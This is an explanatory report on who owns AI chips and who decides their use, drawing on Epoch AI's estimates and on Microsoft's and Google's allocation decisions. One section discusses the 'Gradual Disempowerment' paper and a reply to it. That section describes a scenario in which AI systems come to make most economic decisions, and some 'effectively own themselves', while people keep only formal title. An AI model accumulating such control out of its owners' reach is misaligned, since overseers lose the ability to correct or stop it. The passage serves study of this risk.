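# Who owns AI computing power and who decides how it is used

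## What it means to own compute and to decide its use

"Compute" means the computing capacity on which artificial intelligence runs. It consists of specialised chips, the data centers that house them, and the time for which someone can use them. AI chips perform enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel, and these make up most of the computation in a modern AI model. The best-known AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, which first made them for video games. Google and Amazon design their own. Because chips differ widely in speed, analysts convert mixed stocks into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a model from 2022) that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses this unit to estimate the world's stock.

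AI chips work in groups of thousands, in data centers that supply electricity, cooling and fast network links. The largest owners of data centers, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in most counts, Oracle. They use part of their capacity for their own products, and most rent out another part through the cloud. Cloud customers pay to use the machines over the internet, and the machines stay in the owner's building. Frontier developers, the companies or divisions that build the most capable AI models, differ in how they obtain compute. Google DeepMind uses chips that belong to its parent company, while OpenAI and Anthropic have rented much of what they use.

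A workload is a piece of computing that someone submits to run on chips. A training run is a workload that produces or improves a model by adjusting its internal numbers using large amounts of text or other data. The biggest training runs occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Each task requires many rounds of inference, and the agent may also start other agents (subagents) or submit its own workloads.

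People, companies, universities and governments legally own all of this equipment. Whether people also decide what it does, and how many of them decide, are separate questions. People make the decisions both in a company where three executives settle everything and in one where 3,000 engineers each start their own experiments, but influence is spread much more widely in the second.

### One chip, seven decisions

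At a big company, senior executives propose buying chips such as the H100 for a large data center, and the board of directors approves the spending. The board often approves tens of thousands of chips at once, well before anyone knows which workloads they will run.

A chip's owner either uses it or leases it. A lease or cloud contract gives a tenant the use of the chip for a stated time and price. Executives on both sides sign large contracts, while a customer with a credit card can get a small one by accepting standard terms on a web page. The tenant then chooses the workloads, though the contract may forbid some.

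The next step is allocation, the division of capacity among customers, products, teams or projects. In a company that sells cloud services and trains models, senior executives decide how to split capacity among paying customers, the company's own products and research. Department heads divide their shares further, until a team can use, say, 500 chips, including the one in our example.

Initiation is the act of starting or requesting a particular workload. A researcher does this by running a command that launches an experiment, and a chatbot user does it by sending a message, which starts a few seconds of inference. An AI agent can also initiate workloads, for instance by testing code it has just written or handing part of its task to a subagent.

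Approval is a recorded decision, by someone entitled to refuse, to allow a workload or a budget covering many workloads. A large training run usually needs a senior person's consent because it ties up so much capacity. Small workloads rarely need separate consent, because the people who start them draw on a standing budget, which is capacity that a manager approved in advance, and can start as many workloads as fit within it. One approval may therefore cover a single run or a million, so a count of approvals means little without the size of what each one covered.

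Scheduling determines which submitted workloads run on which machines, and when, within an allocation. In large clusters a program does this, because no person could match thousands of waiting jobs to free machines fast enough. People typically set the priorities that the program applies.

Several parties can stop the workload once it is running. Its initiator can cancel it, the scheduling program can evict it to make room for something more urgent, the data center's operators can switch off the machine, and the owner may be able to cut off a tenant who breaks the contract. A court or regulator may be able to order the initiator, operators or owner to act. The power to stop a workload is in one respect weaker than the power to refuse approval, because it works only if someone notices in time and knows which workload to stop.

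These decisions can easily fall to seven different parties, and legal title identifies only the one that bought the chip. A hyperscaler buys the chip, and a frontier developer rents it. The developer's executives allocate it to a research team, whose manager approves a monthly budget. A researcher's agent starts the experiment, a program places it on the machine, and an engineer on night duty has the authority to end it.

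### Why the human-owned share stays at 100%

The simplest measure of human influence over compute would be the human-owned share, meaning the fraction of all chips that belong to people or to organisations that people own or govern. Under current law, that share is necessarily 100%. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot own property, so every chip with an owner belongs to a person or to an organisation that people own or govern.

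The human-owned share of compute does not indicate whether people or AI systems decide how it is used. Suppose two data centers have 100,000 chips each. In one, researchers start every workload and managers approve it. In the other, AI agents start every workload under a standing budget that an executive renews once a year without reading the reports. Both have a human-owned share of 100%. The probability of observing that share is 1 whether people or AI systems decide, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and, by Bayes' rule, the observation leaves the odds between the two possibilities unchanged. Better ownership data would not help, because the share is defined by who owns the chips rather than who decides their use.

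Most AI chips belong to corporations, so shareholders own them only indirectly. Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, pointed out that Henry Ford, in strict legal terms, owned no factories; a corporation owned them, and Ford and his family owned its shares. A corporation could hand its purchasing, allocation and day-to-day management to AI systems one after another, and its chips would still count as human-owned as long as people held the shares.

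Counting owners helps show how many people are involved, since it can show whether five companies or five thousand hold title to the chips. But a company may have millions of shareholders and only a handful of executives who make the decisions, so how many people own a chip depends on how one defines ownership.

### Two accounts of ownership

Economists faced a similar difficulty a century ago, when the largest American corporations each had tens or hundreds of thousands of shareholders. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, Berle and Means (1932) wrote that an investor who surrenders wealth to those in control of a corporation may become "merely recipient of the wages of capital". When Means published the statistics behind the book a year earlier, he defined ownership as having interests in an enterprise, control as having powers over it, and management as acting for it. For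 example, a legal minor may own a business but have almost no power over it, while a guardian with little stake in the business has great power over it.

Means judged who controlled a company by asking who could actually select its board of directors. Where thousands of people held small blocks of stock, most either did not vote or signed their votes over to a committee appointed by the existing management, so the managers could in effect choose their own successors. Among the 200 largest American corporations outside finance at the end of 1929, he classed 44% by number, and 58% by wealth, as controlled by their management. Only 11% by number, and 6% by wealth, were controlled by a group that owned at least half the stock. He admitted that many of these classifications were careful guesses, and later historians disputed how far ownership and control had separated. Cheffins and Bank (2009),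 in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, reviewed the challenges and found that the United States never had a wholesale separation of the two, but judged the thesis still a valid starting point.

Means could not have calculated the 44% from a complete list of shareholders alone. He needed separate evidence about who picked the directors, just as anyone studying control of compute needs separate evidence about who picks the workloads. The comparison is limited because in 1929 power had moved from some people to other people, whereas some of the power over compute may move to software.

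*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) treats ownership and control as the same thing. No contract can list everything that may happen to an asset, so the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. Grossman and Hart define ownership as this residual control right. In their example, a publisher contracts with a printer for a certain number of copies. If the book sells well and the contract doesn't mention a second printing, the owner of the press decides whether there will be one. They add that ownership is never absolute. For example, a firm may need a lender's consent to sell a machine, or may give another firm specific authority over its machines.

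On this view, the rental contract determines who decides how a rented chip is used. If it gives a tenant three years of use but does not mention subletting idle hours, the owner decides whether the tenant may sublet them. If it lets the tenant decide nearly every use, the owner's residual right covers little during those three years, and title is a poor guide to who decides.

Hart (2017) argues in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, that buying an asset gives a company little protection if it cannot replace the manager who runs it. A power plant that depends on the coal mine next door can buy the mine, order its manager to dig cleaner coal, and dismiss her if she refuses. But if nobody can replace her, she can demand a huge raise before she complies. Hart had human managers in mind, but his reasoning extends naturally to a company that owns its chips and can operate them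 only through an AI system that it cannot replace. Such a company would keep the residual right of control but have difficulty using it.

### Can owners delegate without losing influence?

Two recent texts disagree about what happens if AI systems take over work and decisions while people still own things. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. According to the paper, the economy serves human wants partly because people deliberately steer it through purchases, strikes and boycotts, but more importantly because it cannot run without human labour and judgment. If AI replaces both, the economy has less reason to serve people. Competition speeds the process, because a firm that insists on strict human oversight would probably fall behind rivals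 that hand decisions to faster systems.

In the milder scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues, called relative disempowerment, people stay rich. They draw income from capital, government redistribution or a basic income, and standard economic measures look excellent. But people play a shrinking part in economic decisions, and almost all economic activity might eventually go into AI operations, such as building "vast computing infrastructure" for purposes that no longer matter to them. People would still own 100% of compute at every stage, so finding that they do is no evidence against this scenario. The total number of chips would rise steeply, but that would also happen if people wanted more AI services.

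The reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from an online forum, accepts that people may stop earning wages but argues that they would not lose economic power as a result, because they own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages either, all income is capital income and goes to human owners, who can have capable AI invest it for them. It adds that competition does not push towards AI systems owning capital themselves, because an owner could let them make money without any oversight and still keep the proceeds.

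The reply's author expects that even AI systems that earned wages would earn very little, because people can quickly build more compute and run more copies, which pushes wages down towards the cost of running a copy. The systems would spend those wages renting the chips they run on, so the money would go to the chips' owners. A critic in the comments objected that companies also face competition, yet sometimes earn more than their costs, invest the surplus and gain a lasting advantage. The author conceded that wages would probably not fall all the way to the running cost, but expected them to come close.

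*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the concern that a small number of people will own nearly everything. It estimates that scenarios in which all people lose power, even though AI systems reliably do what people want, are roughly a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong aims. If that is right, the distribution of compute ownership matters more than the total, and the figures to watch would be how many separate people ultimately own the chips and how unequal their holdings are.

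Both texts mention that AI systems might come to own property. Kulveit and colleagues remark in passing that some systems may "effectively own themselves". The reply considers companies that consist only of AI and hold property in their own name. Its author would want a human to be the ultimate owner unless there were strong evidence that the AI could be trusted. A rule requiring a human owner would keep the human-owned share at 100%, whatever that owner did.

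The disagreement is over whether an owner who has delegated everything still has influence. A defender of the paper, apparently Kulveit himself, answered the reply with the example of the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its forerunners collected customs for kings who had a large say in the rates and could spend the money. It still collects in the king's name, but he has practically no say in the rates or the spending. Income from chips could likewise go into accounts in people's names while those people had little to do with how it was earned or spent. Another participant doubted the comparison because English kings lost their powers through rebellion, an execution and a deposition, which is closer to an open takeover than to a gradual, unnoticed loss of control. That is a reasonable historical objection, but it doesn't refute the narrower point that someone can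 keep a title after losing the power that once came with it. Economists describe this as a gap between formal and real authority.

Both sides expect AI systems to make a growing share of decisions, so a log showing that agents start nine in ten workloads would not settle their disagreement. It could be evidence of delegation, as the reply holds, or a symptom of the problem the paper describes. Their predictions differ when an owner, or a manager acting for one, wants something other than what the systems are doing. If the reply is right, that person can find out what is running, refuse the next budget or stop the workload, and the change will take effect with consequences the owner can bear. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, that person will increasingly lack the knowledge to object, or will find that objecting means falling behind competitors who do not.

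## Epoch AI's counts of chip owners and chip users

Chip makers rarely disclose who buys their products, and buyers rarely disclose how many chips they have. Two estimates from Epoch AI fill part of this gap. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) estimates who owned AI chips at the end of 2025, and *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates who was using them at that time. OpenAI owned too few chips to appear among the owners, but it may have had more compute available than any other AI developer.

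### From Nvidia's revenue to a list of owners

The owner count starts with how many chips each maker has sold. Epoch AI works this out mainly from the makers' reported revenue and estimates of average chip prices, and adds volume figures where companies or analysts have given them. The count covers chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. It omits chips Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which exist in much smaller numbers.

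Some chips are easy to assign. Epoch credits all of Google's own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), to Google, and all of Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon. It credits Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group. The rule for TPUs may not last, because Broadcom, which supplies them to Google, plans to sell some to outside customers such as Anthropic.

Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute and are much harder to assign to owners, since Nvidia has many customers and often sells to them through companies that assemble servers. But Nvidia tells investors roughly how much of its data center revenue comes from its largest buyers. For most of 2025, it said "large cloud service providers" accounted for about half, which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026, it said its top five customers, apparently the same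 four plus Meta, accounted for slightly over half. If so, the original four's share had fallen a little by the end of the year.

Epoch uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among the companies. Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025, Meta for 9.3%, Amazon for 7.5% and Alphabet, Google's parent company, for 5.6%. Omdia, a research firm, estimated chip counts for 2024: 485,000 for Microsoft, 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon, 169,000 for Google and 125,000 for Oracle. Epoch takes rounded averages and converts them to shares of data center revenue, which made up about 88% of Nvidia's total, so Microsoft's 19% of all revenue becomes a little over 21% of data center revenue.

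The analysts' estimates stop in early 2025, and Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. Epoch AI therefore checks the shares against capital expenditure, the money that companies report spending on buildings and equipment. If Meta had kept an 11% share of Nvidia's data center revenue, its purchases from Nvidia would have fallen as a fraction of its capital expenditure in 2025. That is unlikely because Meta's spending was growing mainly because of AI, so Epoch AI raised its share to about 13%. The check is weaker for Google and Amazon because both spend heavily on their own chips, and Amazon also spends heavily on warehouses.

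The final shares for 2025 are 21% for Microsoft, 13% for Meta, about 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7–8% for Oracle. Epoch chose these shares partly so that they would add up to what Nvidia had disclosed, and calls this "an exercise in reconciliation". The total for the five companies is therefore more certain than the split between them.

Hyperscalers' share of revenue slightly understates their share of chips, because the biggest buyers pay less per chip. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and receive a discount *d*, each dollar they spend buys (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average dollar. If *h* is about half and *d* is between 5% and 10%, they get 3% to 6% more chips than their share of revenue suggests.

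Epoch estimates two owners' holdings from their data centers instead of from sales. For xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, it uses the capacity of the company's two large sites near Memphis. For CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips), it uses the electrical power that the company reports. This implies that CoreWeave had about 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, including chips that were waiting for a building. As an independent check, the fleet Epoch estimates would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025 at typical rental prices with 80% of the chips in use, close to the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported.

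Almost every input is uncertain, so Epoch gives each one a range. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value from every range and calculates how much each company owned. Epoch reports the median result as its main estimate, with a 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch thinks, every hyperscaler probably owned more, so two companies' intervals can overlap even when their order is fairly certain.

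### Why one post has 71% and another two-thirds

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google held about a quarter of the world total, or roughly 5 million H100 equivalents. Its TPUs accounted for almost 4 million of those, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Companies in mainland China together held just over 5% of the world total.

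Another Epoch AI post puts the share of the same five companies at "about two-thirds", up from about 60%. Double counting probably explains why this is lower than 71%. On 15 April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) reported that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category "Other", and so had counted them twice. This inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%, without changing the five companies' holdings. If they owned 71% of about 20 million H100e, they had 14.2 million, which is 68% of the inflated total of 21 million. The dates do not fit perfectly, because the announcement of 6 April already gives "over 70%", nine days before Epoch reported the error, but Epoch may have edited the announcement later. The simulation's intervals would not reflect a mistake like this, because they allow only for uncertainty in the inputs.

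Smuggling also makes the counts less certain. Epoch originally left out chips that reached China in breach of American export controls, but added an estimate of them on 30 April. The estimate ranges from about 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e for 2024 and 2025, compared with a median estimate of 400,000 for Nvidia chips that Chinese customers bought officially. Even at the top of the range, Chinese companies would have far less computing power than the American hyperscalers combined.

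All these figures also depend on the unit, H100e, which compares chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision calculations common in AI. But a chip that runs finished models also needs enough memory and fast enough access to it. Epoch AI notes that the conversion is most accurate for training, where raw speed is usually the limit. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), used a measure designed for AI agents' workloads and found that the world's chip capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, while total 8-bit speed grew 2.6 times. Google has a quarter of the world's H100e, but its share of the capacity to run agents may be different.

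### What counts as owning a chip

Epoch AI assigns ownership "informally without strict legal/financial criteria" and advises against using its figures to value companies' assets. Outside investors partly own the chips in some data centers, often through a joint venture, but Epoch credits those chips to the technology company. It does this for Colossus 2, the larger of xAI's two sites. Lenders may also have a claim on chips that a company has pledged as security for a loan.

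Epoch's most important counting rule is that when an AI developer rents chips from a cloud company, the chips are credited to the cloud company. As a result, OpenAI and Anthropic have no entries of their own, and the entries for Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave include more chips than those companies use themselves.

A chip can also be rented out more than once. Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers. A single customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. When Microsoft rents out a CoreWeave chip, CoreWeave owns the chip, Microsoft decides which customer gets it, and that customer decides what to run. Epoch counts the chip as CoreWeave's. So the 71% leaves out capacity that hyperscalers can allocate but don't own, and includes capacity that they own but have promised to others for years.

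Epoch says the count is meant to show "which companies control the world's AI compute", but also warns on the page presenting it that it "tracks ownership, not usage". The two statements are compatible under Grossman and Hart's definition, because the owner of a rented chip keeps the residual right. That right may leave the owner little to decide in OpenAI's case, since OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, describes five years as typical, and a chip may be outdated by then.

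Some chips are also counted before anyone can use them. Epoch generally counts a chip once its maker has booked the sale, which may happen when a server assembler receives it. The server then has to reach its owner and be installed, which can take weeks or months. About 20 million H100e had left the makers by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's May newsletter article *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million were running if the delay averages one quarter, and 12 million if it averages two.

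### The same chips counted by user

The user count covers five American developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines "used" compute as capacity available to a developer, whether or not the chips are busy. The count includes compute for research, training and inference.

OpenAI is the easiest to estimate because it has published its capacity, measured in electrical power. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions matched the mix of chips Nvidia had been selling shortly before. For example, if Nvidia sold a million H100s that need 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s that need 1,000, H100s would account for 60% of the power. If OpenAI then added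 100 megawatts, 60 would go to H100s and 40 to A100s, enough for 40,000 chips of each kind.

The estimate for December 2025 is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The interval is wide partly because the 1.9 gigawatts might include cooling and other overheads, in which case OpenAI had fewer chips. Epoch thinks it 90% likely that the figure covers only computing equipment. A separate calculation based on spending gives nearly the same result. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which implies 1.64 million H100e at the rental prices of the time. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 H100e from power and 506,000 from spending.

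The evidence on Anthropic is poorer. Epoch relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic, a direct competitor, had 1.4 gigawatts. From this, Epoch estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million. By the memo's figures, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but its reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its compute late in the year, and many of its chips are cheaper ones from Amazon and Google, which could explain the gap. A single campus in Indiana, which Amazon reportedly built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e, so the true figure is unlikely to be far below the interval.

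Epoch AI derives its user counts for Google and Meta from its owner counts. Google owned an estimated 4.98 million H100e, of which about 69%, or 3.42 million, was running. DeepMind had roughly 46% of the running chips, or 1.58 million H100e, with an interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million. Epoch bases the 46% on one public statement by Google and a good deal of guesswork.

So DeepMind could use about 3.4 million fewer H100e than its parent owned. Roughly 1.6 million of these had not yet come into service, and the other 1.8 million were running for Google's cloud customers and its other products. Almost half of the gap therefore comes from the delay in bringing chips into service, and only the rest reflects a choice about who gets them.

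Meta owned about 2.31 million H100e, of which 1.72 million were running. It doesn't rent them out through a cloud business, but it uses many for recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. The main uncertainty is how many were left for Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that develops its most advanced models.

Meta has given mixed hints about how it divides its AI spending between its recommender systems and its AI lab. Early in 2025 it said that most of that year's capital expenditure would go to its "core business". This limits the lab's share less than it seems to, because the core business also needs things other than AI. In Epoch's example, 70% of the spending goes to AI, and the core business takes 51% of the total, including the 30% unrelated to AI. Recommender systems then receive only 21% of the total, or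 30% of the money for AI. Later in 2025 Meta began recruiting AI researchers at enormous salaries, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". Outside analysts estimate that the split is roughly even.

Epoch's median estimate of the share that goes to Meta's lab is just over half, with a range of 33% to 80%, and Epoch admits that this estimate is "vibe-sy". Including a small amount of rented capacity, Epoch estimates that the lab has about 1 million H100e, with an interval of 0.61 to 1.64 million.

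The chips xAI owned and the chips it used were almost the same. Its two sites held about 554,000 H100e, and it had perhaps 61,000 more at smaller sites or from cloud companies. The documentation gives a total of 635,000 and the Epoch AI announcement a few days later gives 615,000, a difference well within the uncertainty. Ownership and use diverged in 2026, when SpaceX began leasing capacity to other developers.

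| Developer | Owned by the developer or its parent (H100e, end of 2025) | Available to the developer (H100e, December 2025) | 90% interval for available compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Very little | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 4.98 million | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | Very little | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2.31 million | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
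| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | About 0.55 million | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million |

The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been the largest user. The gap between owning and using computing power remains clear despite this uncertainty. DeepMind used little more than half of what Google owned, even at the top of its interval. At the bottom of its interval, OpenAI still used more than a million H100e, almost all owned by other companies.

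### Probably less than half of the world's compute

In its newsletter article, Epoch AI concluded that these five developers together probably had less than half of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, though it described the underlying estimates as more tentative than its usual data. The September figures support that conclusion, but the margin depends on how long chips take to install. If installation takes one quarter, 16 million H100e were running, and the medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million, or 38%. If it takes two quarters, only 12 million were running, and the developers' total falls to about 5.7 million, or 47%, because Google and Meta would also have had fewer working chips.

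Nobody has published a full breakdown of the rest. Epoch suggests it may include compute used by smaller developers of language models, by people and companies running freely downloadable models, and for recommender systems and models for images, sound, biology and robotics. So at least half of the world's running compute may have an estimated owner but no estimated user.

Use looks much less concentrated than ownership, with five developers at about 38% and five owners at 71%, partly because of how Epoch defines a user. It counts Meta's AI lab but leaves out Meta's recommender systems, although both answer to the same chief executive. Meta as a whole had about 1.8 million running H100e available, slightly more than the median for OpenAI.

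The developers' share may also be rising quickly. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI illustrates the trend with a simple extrapolation. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's compute and their share grew by a third each year, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI doubts that such growth could continue without a far larger build-out of data centers.

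Epoch does not appear to have extended either count beyond December 2025. Its *AI chips* page lists an update of the underlying sales data on 24 November 2026 and a new dataset on where chips are located, but no newer owner or user count. The location data suggest that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. These shares don't show who owns the chips, since American companies also build data centers abroad.

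The figures from the end of 2025 will soon be out of date because chip sales are growing quickly. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The total stock tripled to about 20 million H100e in 2025, so buyers added some 13 million that year. If sales kept growing at the same rate, they would add over 30 million in 2026, more than all the chips in the owner count. Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, about half of Google's TPU stock nine months earlier.

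### What the user count leaves out

When customers use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, the models run on chips that Microsoft provides. Epoch AI thinks that its figure for OpenAI probably excludes these chips, and that including them might raise the total by as much as about a quarter. In the newsletter article, it adds that OpenAI "doesn't have operational control" over them. OpenAI cannot, for example, take the chips away from Microsoft's customers and use them for research.

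Anthropic has similar arrangements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but Epoch AI includes those chips in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for the compute and records all of the revenue. OpenAI did not pay for Microsoft's chips and historically recorded only 20% of the revenue. Epoch notes that in both cases the developer may be unable to move the chips to other work. Whether a chip counts as "used" by the developer therefore depends on accounting rules, even where those rules give little indication of who can redirect it. The effect is larger for OpenAI than for Anthropic, where such chips made up roughly 10% of the total in 2025.

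The case is hard to fit into any list with one user per chip, because Microsoft decides how much capacity to set aside, its customers start each request, and OpenAI built the model that processes it. OpenAI stopped receiving a share of the revenue after a renegotiation in April 2026.

The counts also omit what happens inside each organization that uses the chips. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. The inference served about a billion people, and a far smaller number of employees chose the experiments and training runs. The estimate of 1.74 million H100e combines research and inference, and it would be the same however many people or AI agents had chosen the experiments.

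The estimates for Google and Meta also include a guess at how much compute each company's AI lab received. They do not show who set that amount or what the other departments had asked for.

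## How Microsoft and Google divide their own chips

Microsoft and Google are among the five largest owners of AI chips in Epoch AI's count, and both say they could use more. Each company rents capacity to cloud customers, runs its own AI products and develops AI models. Most of its chips can do any of this work, so when there are too few, someone inside the company has to decide which uses get less than they need.

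### Microsoft serves its own products first

Investors watch the growth of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for signs that the company's spending on AI is paying off. In the last quarter of 2025, Microsoft's capital expenditure was $37.5 billion, about two-thirds of it for short-lived equipment, mainly GPUs and CPUs. Azure's revenue grew 39% from a year earlier. On the earnings call on 28 January 2026, Keith Weiss, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, said that spending was growing faster than investors had expected and Azure perhaps a little more slowly, and asked what return the spending would bring (Microsoft, 2026).

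Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, answered that Azure's growth depended on how much capacity the company chose to give it. New chips went first to Microsoft's own AI products, whose use was growing quickly. She named Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Word, Excel and other office programs, and GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code. Research and product development came next, and Azure's customers got "the remainder". If Azure had received every GPU that came online in the second half of 2025, she said, its growth would have been over 40 percent.

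Hood's figure gives only a minimum for the sales that Azure missed. Azure's revenue reached $33.2 billion in the September quarter of 2026, up 48% in a year (Martin, 2026, *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*). It had grown 40% the year before, so two years earlier it was about $16 billion. Each percentage point of growth in late 2025 was therefore worth about $160 million a quarter, or slightly more. Growth of just over 40% instead of 39% would have meant less than $200 million in extra sales, but "over 40" could also mean a much higher rate. The comparison also omits older chips that were already serving Copilot or research, and a GPU that arrived in December could have earned only a few weeks' revenue that quarter. Outsiders therefore cannot use the growth rate to calculate how many chips Microsoft kept for itself.

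Azure's supply is less predictable because it gets chips last. Suppose Microsoft receives 100,000 new GPUs and gives 30,000 to Copilot and 20,000 to research, leaving 50,000 for Azure. If late deliveries cut the total to 80,000 and Copilot and research still get their full amounts, Azure gets 30,000, so a 20% cut for the company becomes a 40% cut for Azure. Azure also gains the most when Microsoft has extra capacity. In the same quarter, Microsoft used its existing machines more efficiently, moved some of the freed capacity to Azure and sold it immediately.

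Some Azure customers are much better protected from the shortage than others. Hood told another analyst that contracts with some of the largest customers cover GPUs for their entire useful life, so Microsoft has no say over those chips until they are nearly worthless. OpenAI alone accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion that customers had committed to pay Microsoft. The shortage probably affects mainly customers who want to start or expand without a long contract. Hood did not say which customers had gone without, but in July she cited spot-market prices, which buyers pay for immediate access, as a sign that demand exceeded supply.

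The people who benefit from Microsoft's order of priority are often paying customers too. Businesses were paying for 15 million Microsoft 365 Copilot seats by January, so part of Hood's choice was between selling a finished AI product and renting out the machines. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, defended the choice on the call, saying that winning a Copilot customer mattered as much as winning an Azure customer, since either may bring in revenue for years, and that "we don't want to maximize just one business of ours". He also argued that investors should think of compute as research spending.

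Microsoft may follow this order less strictly than Hood's answer suggests. It had just brought its own new chip, the Maia 200, into service. Nadella said the first of these chips would run models and generate training data for the superintelligence team, which develops Microsoft's own advanced models. He said they would also run models for Copilot and for Foundry, the service through which Azure customers use AI models, so outside customers would be among the chip's first users.

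### The order in other calls

Hood ranked the uses while explaining why Azure had not grown faster, so she had a reason to stress how much capacity had gone elsewhere. In her prepared remarks earlier on the call, she listed the same uses without ranking them and spoke of balancing them. She did much the same three months before, on the call of 29 October 2025, when she named Azure, the company's own applications, research and the replacement of old servers as the most important uses for which capacity was short (Microsoft, 2025). She also described a large, flexible fleet that Microsoft can use "for anyone and for any purpose". If that is right, technical limits do little to restrict the executives' choice of who gets the chips.

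Nadella said on the October 2025 call that Microsoft makes part of this choice before any chip arrives, when it decides which customers to accept. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* quotes him as saying that the company would turn down business too concentrated on one kind of demand, because it had to fund its own research and models, and that he felt better the day after each refusal.

By the call of 29 April 2026, Azure's growth had risen to 40%. Karl Keirstead, an analyst at the bank UBS, asked whether Hood had a general framework for dividing new capacity between Microsoft's products and outside customers. She gave no proportions and said she expected the pressure between the two to continue, according to the transcript (Microsoft, 2026). She also expected capacity to remain short until at least the end of 2026; six months earlier, she had forecast a shortage until at least June.

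On its 29 July call, Microsoft (2026) reported that Azure had grown by 43%. Hood said the company had used its machines more efficiently and installed new ones faster, and that customers had quickly bought the extra capacity. Neither she nor Nadella repeated the order she had given in January. Growth reached 48% in the following quarter, and Microsoft forecast 49–50% for the quarter after that. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft's Surging Cloud Sales Show AI Spending Paying Off* reports that some cloud capacity Microsoft had ordered from other companies arrived late, so supply was still a problem.

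Azure's faster growth has simpler explanations than a decision by executives to give it higher priority. Microsoft was adding about a gigawatt of data center capacity each quarter, which would increase what was left for Azure even if the order of priority stayed the same. Microsoft had also roughly quadrupled the amount of work its machines could do for Copilot since the start of the year, so it could serve more Copilot users without giving them more chips. Paid Copilot seats doubled to 30 million between January and July.

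Azure's growth rate is also an imperfect measure of what outside customers receive, because some of that growth came from Microsoft's own products. Hood said in July that heavier use of GitHub Copilot, one of the products she had put first in January, had helped Azure's results.

On the call of 28 October 2026, Nadella still wanted a broad range of business customers and dismissed the idea of relying on "four customers who buy a lot of capacity" (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). He would accept very large orders, however, if the price was right. Microsoft's arrangements with OpenAI brought in $10 billion that quarter, about 11% of its total sales, so it was already relying heavily on one such customer.

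### Competition for Google's chips

Google's shortage now affects its own AI researchers. A May 2026 Bloomberg article, which The Star carried as *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing*, describes Google's cloud and search businesses and Google DeepMind competing for the company's TPUs. It is based on interviews with current and former employees. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher and professor emeritus at the University of Washington, said that "every TPU has three suitors" and that a researcher with a speculative project is at a disadvantage against a customer who brings in revenue.

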